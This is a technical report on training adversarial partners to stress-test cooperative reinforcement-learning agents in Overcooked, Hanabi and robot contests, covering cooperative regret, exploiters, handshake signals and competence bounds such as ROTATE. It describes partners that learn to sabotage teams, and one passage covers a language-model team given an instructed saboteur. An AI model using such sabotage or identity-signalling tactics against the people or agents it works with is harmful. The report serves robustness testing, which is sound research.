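# Credible adversarial partners for testing cooperative AI agents

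## Cooperative agents, partners and how they are scored

A cooperative AI agent is a program that works with people or other programs towards a shared goal, such as a robot that feeds a patient or a player in a team card game. Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. The agent needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest partner to provide is a copy of itself. Teams trained this way can play extremely well. In the card game Hanabi, one method averages 24.61 out of a maximum of 25 points. Yet Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still called play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, an unsolved problem.

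An agent that works well with the partners it trained with can still fail with others. To find those partners, a developer can recruit people, which is slow and expensive, or pair the agent with existing programs, which is cheaper but may never expose the flaw. A third option is to train a partner specifically to make the team fail. This report calls the agent being examined the tested agent (papers also call it the victim, the ego agent or the cooperator) and the policy that probes it the test partner (elsewhere the adversary, attacker or exploiter).

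### Games, policies and returns

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, for whatever it observes. When a tested agent with policy $\pi$ plays alongside a partner with policy $\mu$, the team's return is the total reward it can expect:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some papers leave $\gamma$ out and add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. A best response to $\mu$ is any policy that earns the highest possible return with $\mu$, and there may be several.

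Games differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, which is what most of the literature means by "cooperative". In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the game of chicken as one example. If one player keeps going and the other gives way, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both keep going, each gets −10, so the two rivals share an interest in avoiding that outcome.

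How much a partner's behaviour matters depends on the type of game. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*, the players can each take their half from different equilibria without losing anything, so an agent that finds any equilibrium has a worst-case guarantee. Common-payoff games have no such guarantee. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the program assumes its partner will pick the best branch and expects 8 points, but the human again makes a mistake and both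 get 1.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play is training against copies of oneself, and the self-play score is the return of a policy paired with its own copy. The cross-play score is the return of two policies that did not train together. Since the two seats in a game can carry different jobs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both seatings:

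$$XP(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\big[V(\pi_1\text{ in seat 1},\,\pi_2\text{ in seat 2})+V(\pi_2\text{ in seat 1},\,\pi_1\text{ in seat 2})\big]$$

Researchers usually run the same training program several times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices), pair up the resulting agents, and subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. A large gap means the agents depend on habits they picked up with their own training partners. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "self-play" to mean a partner playing with its best response.

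*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how such a gap arises. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pick the same one. Agents trained together, in what is called self-play, settle on a lever and score 1.0, while agents from separate runs match only by luck, about one time in ten. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9, two strangers who both reason well should choose it, because it is the only lever that stands out and guessing among the other nine scores about 0.11 on average. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because a team that trains together can always score more with a lever worth 1.0. Other-Play, the paper's proposed training method, pairs an agent with a version of itself whose interchangeable labels have been shuffled, and it finds the 0.9 lever.

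Self-play produces brittle cooperators partly because the agents form arbitrary conventions. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe how an agent typically keeps following the convention it formed in training when a person adopts a different strategy.

The other reason is that the agent stops practising the situations it handles badly. Suppose a cooking agent freezes whenever a plate sits on an unusual counter. In a zero-sum game, the opposing copy would gain by causing that situation, so it would recur until the agent learned to handle it. In a common-payoff game, both copies lose reward when the agent freezes, so both learn to keep plates off that counter. The agent still has the weakness, but the situation that exposes it no longer comes up in training. Lauffer and colleagues start from the observation that self-play in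 cooperative settings avoids the other player's weaknesses because exposing them lowers the shared reward.

Training in varied environments does not necessarily prepare agents for new partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had trained by self-play across many versions of a small foraging task. These agents coped well when the goals moved to new places but did worse with a new partner. When both changed, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners.

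### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated tasks. Carroll and colleagues adapted one of them from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and serve it, earning 20 points per soup. In the cramped room layout, either cook can do every job, and the main difficulty is that they get in each other's way. In the forced coordination layout, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so one has to pass things to the other.

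Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five coloured stacks, each numbered 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They learn about their own hand from the team's limited supply of hints and from what they can infer from the others' moves.

Lauffer and colleagues use a version of STORM (Spatial-Temporal Representations of Matrix Games), a grid world from Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. In this version, two agents gather red and green coins, and each agent sees only a small area in front of it. When they interact, the game draws one random coin from each agent's collection, and both agents score a point if the colours match.

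In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid. Every agent and every food item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). The standard game mixes cooperation and competition, but *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a fully cooperative variant in which all the agents must pick up each item together.

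*Assistive Gym* (2019) is a physics simulation of robots that give people physical help. The robot's partner is usually a simulated person, which is convenient but risky. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) replaced the simulated person with eight real people in virtual reality and found significant, unexpected shortcomings in the published control policies.

### How much cross-play detects

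Cross-play is an easy first check, and sometimes it is enough to reveal a problem without an adversary. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one self-play method, varying the network design and the seed. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with each other.

Overcooked is less clear-cut. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents on each layout. In forced coordination, the average score fell from 199 in self-play to 138 in cross-play. They then repeated the training with episodes that began in situations collected from mixed pairs, and cross-play rose to 193, although each agent still practised only with its own copy. Most of the gap in that layout therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. Two harder layouts still had a sizeable gap after this training.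 Both kinds of failure are flaws in an agent meant to be robust, but they need different fixes, and a low score isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

In the cramped room, the same experiment found almost no difference between self-play (259) and cross-play (257). This doesn't show that the agents are robust, because ten runs of one training program can share a weakness that cross-play among them won't reveal. Lauffer and colleagues trained a test partner against a self-play agent on this layout and reduced the agent's return from 240 to 4.6, under a constraint meant to keep the partner from simply obstructing it. The two groups trained their agents separately, so the two sets of figures don't describe the same agents. Still, Gessler and colleagues report something similar from informal play in this layout, the simplest of the kitchens. When a human player left plates on several counters,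 agents that Carroll's group had put online stood in corners or picked up and put down the same onion.

The same thing happened with people in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 9.15 points with a leading self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Twenty players is a small sample, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests that good cross-play scores are necessary for working with people but far from sufficient.

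Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play between seeds was a fair stand-in for cross-play between independent implementations. They varied technical details of the training code for Other-Play and kept the eleven versions that played competently with themselves. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. The test covered only one game, and all the agents were trained with the same method.

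### Cooperative regret

A low score with some partner may be the partner's fault. Cooperative regret, which Wang and colleagues define formally, corrects for this by asking how well anyone could have done with that partner:

$$CR(\pi,\mu)=V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)-V(\pi,\mu)$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\mu)$ is a best response to $\mu$. Take an Overcooked partner with whom a best response earns 240 points, or twelve soups, while the tested agent earns 40. The regret is 240 − 40 = 200. If the partner were so clumsy that even a best response earned 50, the same 40 points would mean a regret of 10, and there would be little to hold against the tested agent. A partner who never lets any team score produces a regret of zero.

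In practice a researcher has to train the best response too, and if that training falls short, the measured regret is too small. Zero regret is also not always possible. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents simultaneously grab one of two objects each and succeed only if they grab different ones. One partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that cannot know which partner it faces cannot play the best response to both. If success scores 1, the best it can do is choose between the objects with equal probability, which gives a regret of one half with each partner. An agent can therefore have some worst-case regret even when it cannot be improved.

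### Measuring an agent and training one

Researchers use adversarial partners for two purposes, testing and training, and often move between them without saying so. In a test, the agent's policy is fixed, and the researcher searches for a partner that lowers the agent's return or raises its regret. The result is a finding about that agent. In training, the agent keeps learning while the partners change to exploit its remaining weaknesses, and the aim is a better agent. Lauffer and colleagues offer a version of their method for each purpose. ROTATE is a training method that alternates between generating partners with whom the agent does badly and updating the agent to do better with them. Liang and colleagues also generate partners for training, but design them to imitate recorded play instead of attacking the agent, and judge the outcome by how the agent performs with real people.

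Training and testing require different things from a partner. A training partner has to be one the agent can learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that if the return is low whatever the agent does, the agent gets little signal about how to coordinate. But a training partner can be quite unrealistic and still be useful, provided that the agent gets better at working with partners it hasn't encountered before. A test partner has to support a claim about the agent, whether or not the agent can learn from it, and an unrealistic one may not support any claim that a developer cares about. So when a method produces robust agents, that is good evidence that its partners are useful for training, but only indirect evidence that they are useful for testing.

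A good test must search hard enough to find the agent's flaws, and the failures it finds must reflect those flaws. A developer learns little when a weak search finds almost nothing, as happened with cross-play in the cramped room. But in a common-payoff game, a test partner can always lower the score by refusing to help, against its own interest in the game (self-sabotage), and no agent could prevent that. Developers can address this by restricting the partner, for example by requiring that some agent could do well with it. Any restriction also narrows the search, however, and may exclude partners the agent will one day have to work with.

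## Searching for the most damaging partner without restriction

The simplest way to build a test partner is to reward it whenever the tested agent does badly and leave its behaviour otherwise unrestricted. Researchers developed this method for competitive games, where it exposed serious flaws in agents that had looked strong.

### Turning the tested agent into part of the environment

The developer first freezes the tested agent, so that its policy $\pi$ no longer changes. To the partner, the agent is then just another part of the world, like a door that opens when someone pushes it. The partner acts, the tested agent reacts according to fixed odds, and the partner sees what happens next. The two-player game has become a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The developer gives the partner the tested agent's reward with the sign reversed and trains it until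 it stops improving. The aim is to find

$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)$$

which is the policy that leaves the tested agent with the lowest return.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out this reduction formally. Suppose a function $T$ determines the game's next state from the current state $s$, the tested agent's action $a$ and the partner's action $b$. Once $\pi$ is fixed, the partner faces a new function in which only its own action is left to choose:

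$$T_\pi(s,b)=T(s,a,b),\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

A partner that knows the rules of the game still doesn't know $T_\pi$, because it doesn't know how the tested agent will react. It has to learn this by playing, which requires no access to the agent's internal workings. An outside tester can therefore run the search on any agent they can play against often enough.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen agent is a realistic target, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged. The result may not hold for an agent that keeps learning after release. Reinforcement learning may also fail to find the most damaging partner, so if the trained partner holds the agent to 40 points, the worst case is 40 or lower.

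### The robot contests of 2019

Gleave and colleagues tested the method on four contests between pairs of simulated robots. They attacked policies that another group had published, each trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play against older versions of its opponents. They trained each attacking policy, or adversary, for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

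In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner fails. The blocker from the published policies stopped the runner in 47% of matches. The adversary stopped the runner in 86% of matches without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Any unfamiliar opponent might have confused the runner, so the researchers also tested a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of matches. In a penalty shoot-out, the same two kinds of opponent won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the adversary's success there.

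The researchers then blindfolded the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded runner won 99% of its matches against the same adversary but did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary had been winning by putting its body in positions that disrupted the runner's policy, rather than by blocking well. The failure was also avoidable. The sighted runner won about 14% of its matches against this adversary, and the blindfolded runner's results show that a policy could win at least 99%.

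Sumo between humanoids went differently. The player that falls first loses, so lying down was useless, and the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of its victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did, so the search hadn't found the most damaging opponent for either of them.

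Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. This one lay where the runner would trip over it. Researchers later used the same kind of search on superhuman Go programs.

### Exploiters in the AlphaStar league

One round of retraining had fixed one flaw and left others. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy video game StarCraft II, repeated the cycle of attack and repair throughout 44 days of training in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve learning agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three were main agents, one for each playable race, which DeepMind wanted to make strong. Three main exploiters trained to beat the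 main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

A main exploiter started from a policy that imitated human players, and it earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It only had to be good against the main agents. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting policy so that it could look for a new weakness. The main agents met the frozen copies in later games and learned to counter them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player improve by exposing their flaws.

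The exploiters seem to have helped. In a smaller experiment on one map, main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1540. The rating was 1693 with main exploiters in the league and 1824 with league exploiters as well. During the full run, the main exploiters' performance declined, which Vinyals and colleagues take as one sign that the main agents had become more robust. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better than AlphaStar's at spotting weaknesses.

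All of this evidence is about training. The main agents kept changing while the exploiters learned, so an exploiter's win rate was not a test of the finished agent.

### Why zero-sum games suit the method

In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains whatever the tested agent loses, so the most damaging opponent is a best response to the tested agent. The blocker on the ground is trying to win, even though its behavior looks absurd.

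A zero-sum game also limits how much an opponent can hurt a good player. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random breaks even on average against anyone, so a player who always chooses rock and loses every round to paper is losing because of their own policy.

Rearranging the definition of cooperative regret shows why this matters. The tested agent's return with any partner has two parts:

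$$V(\pi,\mu)=V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)-CR(\pi,\mu)$$

A search for the lowest return can either reduce the best return available with that partner or increase the regret. In rock-paper-scissors, the best available return is never below zero, because against every opponent some policy at least breaks even. A negative score must therefore include some regret.

In many common-payoff games, by contrast, the partner can push the first term down to the lowest return the game allows. The score then collapses even when regret is zero. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason. They note that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games, and give the example of driving, where a driver determined to cause a collision may well hit a car whose driver does everything right.

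### A partner that always picks the worst column

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small common-payoff game. The tested agent chooses a row, the partner chooses a column, and both receive the payoff in the chosen cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the tested agent picks A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. Its expected reward is $p$ if the partner picks C, $1-p$ if the partner picks D, and −1 if the partner picks E. Since $p$ and $1-p$ are never negative, the unrestricted partner picks E every time. The tested agent scores −1 whatever it does, so it cannot learn anything from this partner. A best response to E also earns −1, so the cooperative regret is zero.

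Choosing E also hides a real flaw. An agent that always picks A earns 0 with a partner that always picks D, when it could have earned 1 by picking B. An unrestricted search selects E instead of D because E does one point more damage. Lauffer and colleagues propose a remedy that rules out E, which leaves D as the most damaging choice against this agent.

Lauffer and colleagues call the partner's behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that the search's objective leads a player to "act against its own incentive in the underlying game", the game with the original rewards. In that game, the partner gets −1 for E and at least 0 for C or D, so it always does worse by picking E.

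Self-sabotage means acting against one's own interest, so behaviour that is merely strange or harmful to the other player doesn't count. The blocker that lies on the ground wins its matches, so it isn't sabotaging itself. When Lauffer and colleagues tested the game of chicken, the unrestricted attack and the version that rules out self-sabotage both produced a partner that never gives way, which benefits that partner when the other player does. In their mixed-motive game, where one action takes a point from both players, only the unrestricted partner chose that action.

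An exploiter that profits from the tested agent also has a reason to keep the team working. For example, in *Learning to Contest* (2026), free-riders learn to exploit a group of cooperative agents that has already trained against such behaviour. A lone free-rider did best, while two or more gained little or nothing because the remaining cooperators produced less for them to take. In a common-payoff game, a partner rewarded only for the team's failure has no such reason to keep the team working.

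### What an unrestricted score measures

Lauffer and colleagues ran the unrestricted search against seven agents in a version of STORM where the players cannot see each other's position. The test partner learned to collect no coins, which made a colour match impossible, and all seven agents scored zero. The test therefore did not distinguish a self-play agent that had nearly mastered the game, earning 0.98 by the end of its own training, from two agents that had earned nothing in training.

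In Overcooked's cramped room, the unrestricted partner stood in front of the plate dispenser, and the score was again zero. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the attack revealed no meaningful weakness in the tested agent.

The objective does similar damage in training. One of the STORM agents that learned nothing had trained against an unrestricted partner that sabotaged the game throughout. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds a generative model to limit which partners the search can choose, which can prevent outright sabotage. Even with this limit, a search for the lowest return concentrated on partners that earned little, including one that stood still in a corner.

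An unrestricted score measures how much damage an arbitrary teammate can do. A developer may need to know this if a teammate could break down or fall under someone else's control. But the score can only distinguish between agents if some of them can limit the damage. In the forced coordination kitchen, no agent can do anything about a partner that won't help.

In another Overcooked layout, asymmetric advantages, each cook has everything needed to make soup, and the two share only the pots on the counter between them. Wang and colleagues note that a team can earn high returns there even if its members work independently. A hostile partner might still interfere with the pots, but an agent that scored zero beside an idle partner would clearly be at fault.

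Larger groups can sometimes perform well despite a hostile member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on a survival exercise in which the team has to agree on a ranking. It gave one member the worst possible answer and told it to sabotage the group. The teams did almost as well as they had without a saboteur, and the paper suggests that discussion diluted the saboteur's contribution. This is weaker evidence than a search would give, because the saboteur followed an instruction and was not trained to find the most harmful tactics.

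A developer can count a low score as an avoidable fault only with evidence that another agent would have done better with the same partner. Gleave and colleagues had that evidence once the blindfolded runner started winning. No agent would do better with a STORM partner that never picks up a coin.

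## Requiring the partner to be competent

Searching for the partner that produces the lowest return favours one that nobody could work with. That partner has zero cooperative regret, so the simplest fix is to search for the highest regret instead.

### Searching for regret

Researchers first used regret in this way to design training environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains three policies. An adversary sets the environment's parameters, such as where the walls of a maze go. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to improve, and the antagonist is a second agent that faces the same environment. Both make several attempts, and the method estimates regret as the antagonist's best score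 minus the protagonist's average score:

$$\text{regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the score of an attempt, and $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the attempts of the antagonist and the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the estimated regret, and the protagonist learns to lower it. An unsolvable maze produces zero regret because both agents fail. The estimate is too high when luck affects the score, since the best of several attempts usually beats the average even if the two agents are equally good.

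In a cooperative game, a partner can take the place of the maze, and a best response to that partner can serve as the antagonist. Wang and colleagues built such a version to compare with their own method. They note that the search can start without an exact best response. The antagonist can affect only the first term of the regret, so rewarding it for regret amounts to rewarding it for playing well with the partner.

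Wang and colleagues use a small common-payoff game to show that selecting a partner by regret alone can still produce a poor one. The tested agent chooses the row and the partner chooses the column.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

With a partner that plays X, every agent earns 5 and has zero regret. With a partner that plays Y, the best return is 1, and a tested agent that picks A with probability $p$ earns $p$, so its regret is $1-p$. A search for the partner that maximizes regret therefore selects Y unless the agent always picks A, and Y is also the column that gives every agent its lowest return.

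The partner finds a real flaw, because an agent that picks B loses a point it could have had. But the partner gives up four of the five points before the agent's choice matters. A developer who cares about competent teammates learns little from this partner, and an agent that trains with it practises for very small rewards.

### Adversarial diversity and handshakes

The same objective appears in work on generating varied training partners. Adversarial diversity is a method that looks for teams whose members score well with each other and badly with members of other teams. Suppose a developer already has a set $D$ of policies and wants to add a new one, $\mu$. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, write the basic objective in a form equivalent to

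$$\max_\mu\Big[V(\mu,\mu)-\alpha\max_{\pi\in D}V(\pi,\mu)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much low cross-play counts. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy's own copy is its best response, this is the regret of the most compatible existing policy when it plays with the new one.

This measure is useful because it ignores differences that don't matter. Sarkar and colleagues describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. A method that compares actions would classify the teams as different. But both teams still score well if they swap members, so a search for low cross-play would not count them as two conventions.

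A partner can also get a low cross-play score by working out who it is playing with. In an example of what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake, one cook starts the game by leaving a plate in a strange place. A cook from the same training team picks it up, while an outsider carries on fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook sabotages the game.

Suppose such a partner earns 240 points with anyone who moves the plate, but otherwise blocks the kitchen. A best response moves the plate and earns 240, while a tested agent that has never seen the signal earns nothing. The regret is 240, the highest possible if 240 is the most any team can earn. A second partner carries onions around the kitchen in a direction the tested agent doesn't expect. A best response again earns 240, but the tested agent earns 140, so the regret is 100. The second partner exposes a weakness that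 a developer could fix, but a search for the highest regret selects the handshake partner instead.

A handshake barely lowers the partner's self-play score. Sarkar and colleagues explain that there are many situations a well-trained team never reaches, so what a policy does there has no effect on that score. The partner can use those situations for both the signal and the sabotage, and it may be able to identify an outsider as early as the second time step.

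Ordinary conventions can also begin with a signal, and an agent that misses one may deserve a low score. But two people who misunderstand each other about who fetches the plates can still sort it out and serve soup, whereas no agent can get the team working again after a failed handshake.

### Hiding the partner's identity

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) set out to generate policies that are diverse, strong and "reasonable". A reasonable policy treats interchangeable labels alike, doesn't sabotage the game, and gets worse only gradually when it plays with unfamiliar partners. The sabotage they studied in Hanabi was deliberately playing cards that don't fit, which ends the game quickly.

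Sarkar and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, relies on Hanabi players being unable to see their own cards, which means several different histories can fit what a player has seen. They describe replacing the real history during training with an invented one that fits the same observations. What the player sees is then equally likely to have come from self-play or cross-play, so the player cannot tell when to sabotage. This doesn't carry over to Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen and there is no hidden information to reinterpret.

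Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity), works in fully visible games. It adds a third kind of practice called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the game proceeds with actions drawn from either self-play or cross-play, and the policy learns nothing from them. The game then switches to self-play without warning, and from there the policy learns to earn as much as it can. The full objective is

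$$\max_\mu\Big[V(\mu,\mu)-\alpha V(\pi^*,\mu)+\beta V_M(\mu,\pi^*)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing policy, $V_M$ is the return after the switch, and $\beta$ is its weight. In the kitchen, an untouched plate no longer proves that the other cook is an outsider. A cooperative teammate may be about to take over, and a partner that has started blocking would lose that reward.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the effect of $\beta$ in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, both must move at every step, and they score when they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is an obvious way to sabotage the game. The researchers trained one policy by self-play, then generated a second that was meant to be incompatible with it.

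| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play score | Cross-play with the first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the second policy had the lowest cross-play score, partly because it jumped off the line. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed this behaviour and gave a perfect self-play score. At a weight of 1, the new policy behaved the same as the first policy in 24% of the cross-play games. The weight therefore needs tuning, and a developer who looked only for the lowest cross-play score would have chosen the policy that sabotages.

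The partners were also useful for training. Sarkar and colleagues trained agents on several sets of generated policies and had 25 people play with these agents in Overcooked's coordination ring layout. The agent trained on CoMeDi's policies averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the one trained without mixed-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner.

None of this guarantees that a particular partner will act in good faith. Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity cannot rule out sabotage in general, and they found games in which CoMeDi's policies still sabotage. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* instead searches for regret only among partners that a generative model can produce.

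### Setting a competence bound

ROTATE, whose text Wang and colleagues had revised by September 2026, states the requirement directly. A partner $\mu$ is competent if some agent could earn at least $K$ with it:

$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)\ge K$$

The developer chooses $K$. In a kitchen where the best team earns 240, setting $K$ at 200 rules out a partner that stands still in front of the plates. It also rules out a beginner with whom nobody could earn more than 50, so the bound makes sense only if the agent will not have to work with beginners.

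Ideally, the search would discard every partner below $K$ and find the highest regret among the rest. ROTATE's theory begins with an easier problem, in which the best available return becomes part of the score:

$$\max_\mu\Big[CR(\pi,\mu)+\lambda V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much competence counts. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the competence that any partner maximising this score must have:

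$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)\ge\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max}+\frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return any partner can reach with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner can inflict on the tested agent.

To prove the theorem, let $S$ be the best available return with the selected partner and $X$ the tested agent's return, so that the partner's score is $S-X+\lambda S$. The search could have selected the most competent partner, whose score is at least $\lambda R_{\max}$ because regret is never negative. The selected partner must score at least as high, so $S-X+\lambda S\ge\lambda R_{\max}$. Since $X$ cannot be below $R_{\min}$, $(\lambda+1)S\ge\lambda R_{\max}+R_{\min}$, and dividing by $\lambda+1$ gives the result.

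To guarantee a chosen $K$, the developer needs

$$\lambda\ge\frac{K-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-K}$$

With a maximum return of 240, a minimum of 0 and $K=200$, the required weight is $\lambda=200/40=5$. A weight of 1 would guarantee only 120 points, and raising $K$ to 230 would require a weight of 23. A developer who doesn't know $R_{\min}$ can use the lowest return the game allows, which makes $\lambda$ larger than necessary but keeps the guarantee.

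Weighting competence this heavily can make the search pass over a competent partner with higher regret. Suppose one partner could earn 200 with a best response and earns 0 with the tested agent, while another could earn 240 and earns 200 with the tested agent. Both meet the bound of 200. At $\lambda=5$, the first scores $200+5\times200=1200$ and the second scores $40+5\times240=1240$. The search therefore selects the second partner and reports a regret of 40, although the first has a regret of 200. Someone testing a finished agent would do better to apply $K$ as a cut-off.

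The guarantee also doesn't remove handshakes. The partner with the plate has a best available return of 240 and a regret of 240, so it scores $240+5\times240=1440$. No other partner in this kitchen can score higher than this one, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

### Competence in the middle of an episode

The handshake partner passes because Theorem 1 measures competence only from the start of the episode. A best response moves the plate, so the partner never blocks the kitchen. The partner blocks it only in situations that the tested agent reaches, which raises the regret without changing the best available return. Wang and colleagues say that an objective incentivises sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in such situations.

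ROTATE's full objective therefore measures regret and competence from the middle of episodes as well. It collects situations that arise when the partner plays with its best response (SP) and when it plays with the tested agent (XP). Writing $s$ for the situation where play begins, the objective is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{XP}\big[CR(\pi,\mu,s)+\lambda_1V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu,s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{SP}\big[CR(\pi,\mu,s)+\lambda_2V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu,s)\big]$$

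The best response now has to be the best available from every one of these situations.

In the kitchen example, suppose each situation leaves enough time to earn a full score. Once someone has moved the plate, the handshake partner cooperates with anyone, and the tested agent earns 140 with it.

| Situations reached with | Handshake: best return / regret | Unexpected route: best return / regret |
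|---|---|---|
| the tested agent (XP) | 0 / 0 | 240 / 100 |
| the best response (SP) | 240 / 100 | 240 / 100 |

The handshake partner scores $100+240\lambda_2$. The partner with the unexpected route scores $200+240\lambda_1+240\lambda_2$, which is higher for any weights. Blocking the kitchen no longer raises a partner's score, because the objective now includes the situations in which the blocking occurs.

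Measuring this requires the best response to take over a game that the tested agent has begun. If the simulator allows it, the researcher saves a situation and restarts from it. Otherwise, the two agents swap places at a random moment. Taking over is harder in games with hidden information, since an agent that joins halfway has no memory of the earlier play. For a foraging task with limited vision, Wang and colleagues trained a model to guess the hidden state and gave every agent the same guess. The trained agents' average return was 0.89 with this model and 0.75 without it.

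Theorem 2 gives the matching guarantee. With $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, the selected partner's best available return, averaged over the situations it visits, is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R_{\max}+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R_{\min}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are now also averages over visited situations. If they are again 240 and 0, setting both weights to 5 guarantees an average of 200. But a partner that averages 240 in the situations it reaches with its best response could meet this with an average of only 160 in those it reaches with the tested agent. It could even be useless in a few of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee competence from the start of the episode either, so it isn't simply a stronger version of Theorem 1.

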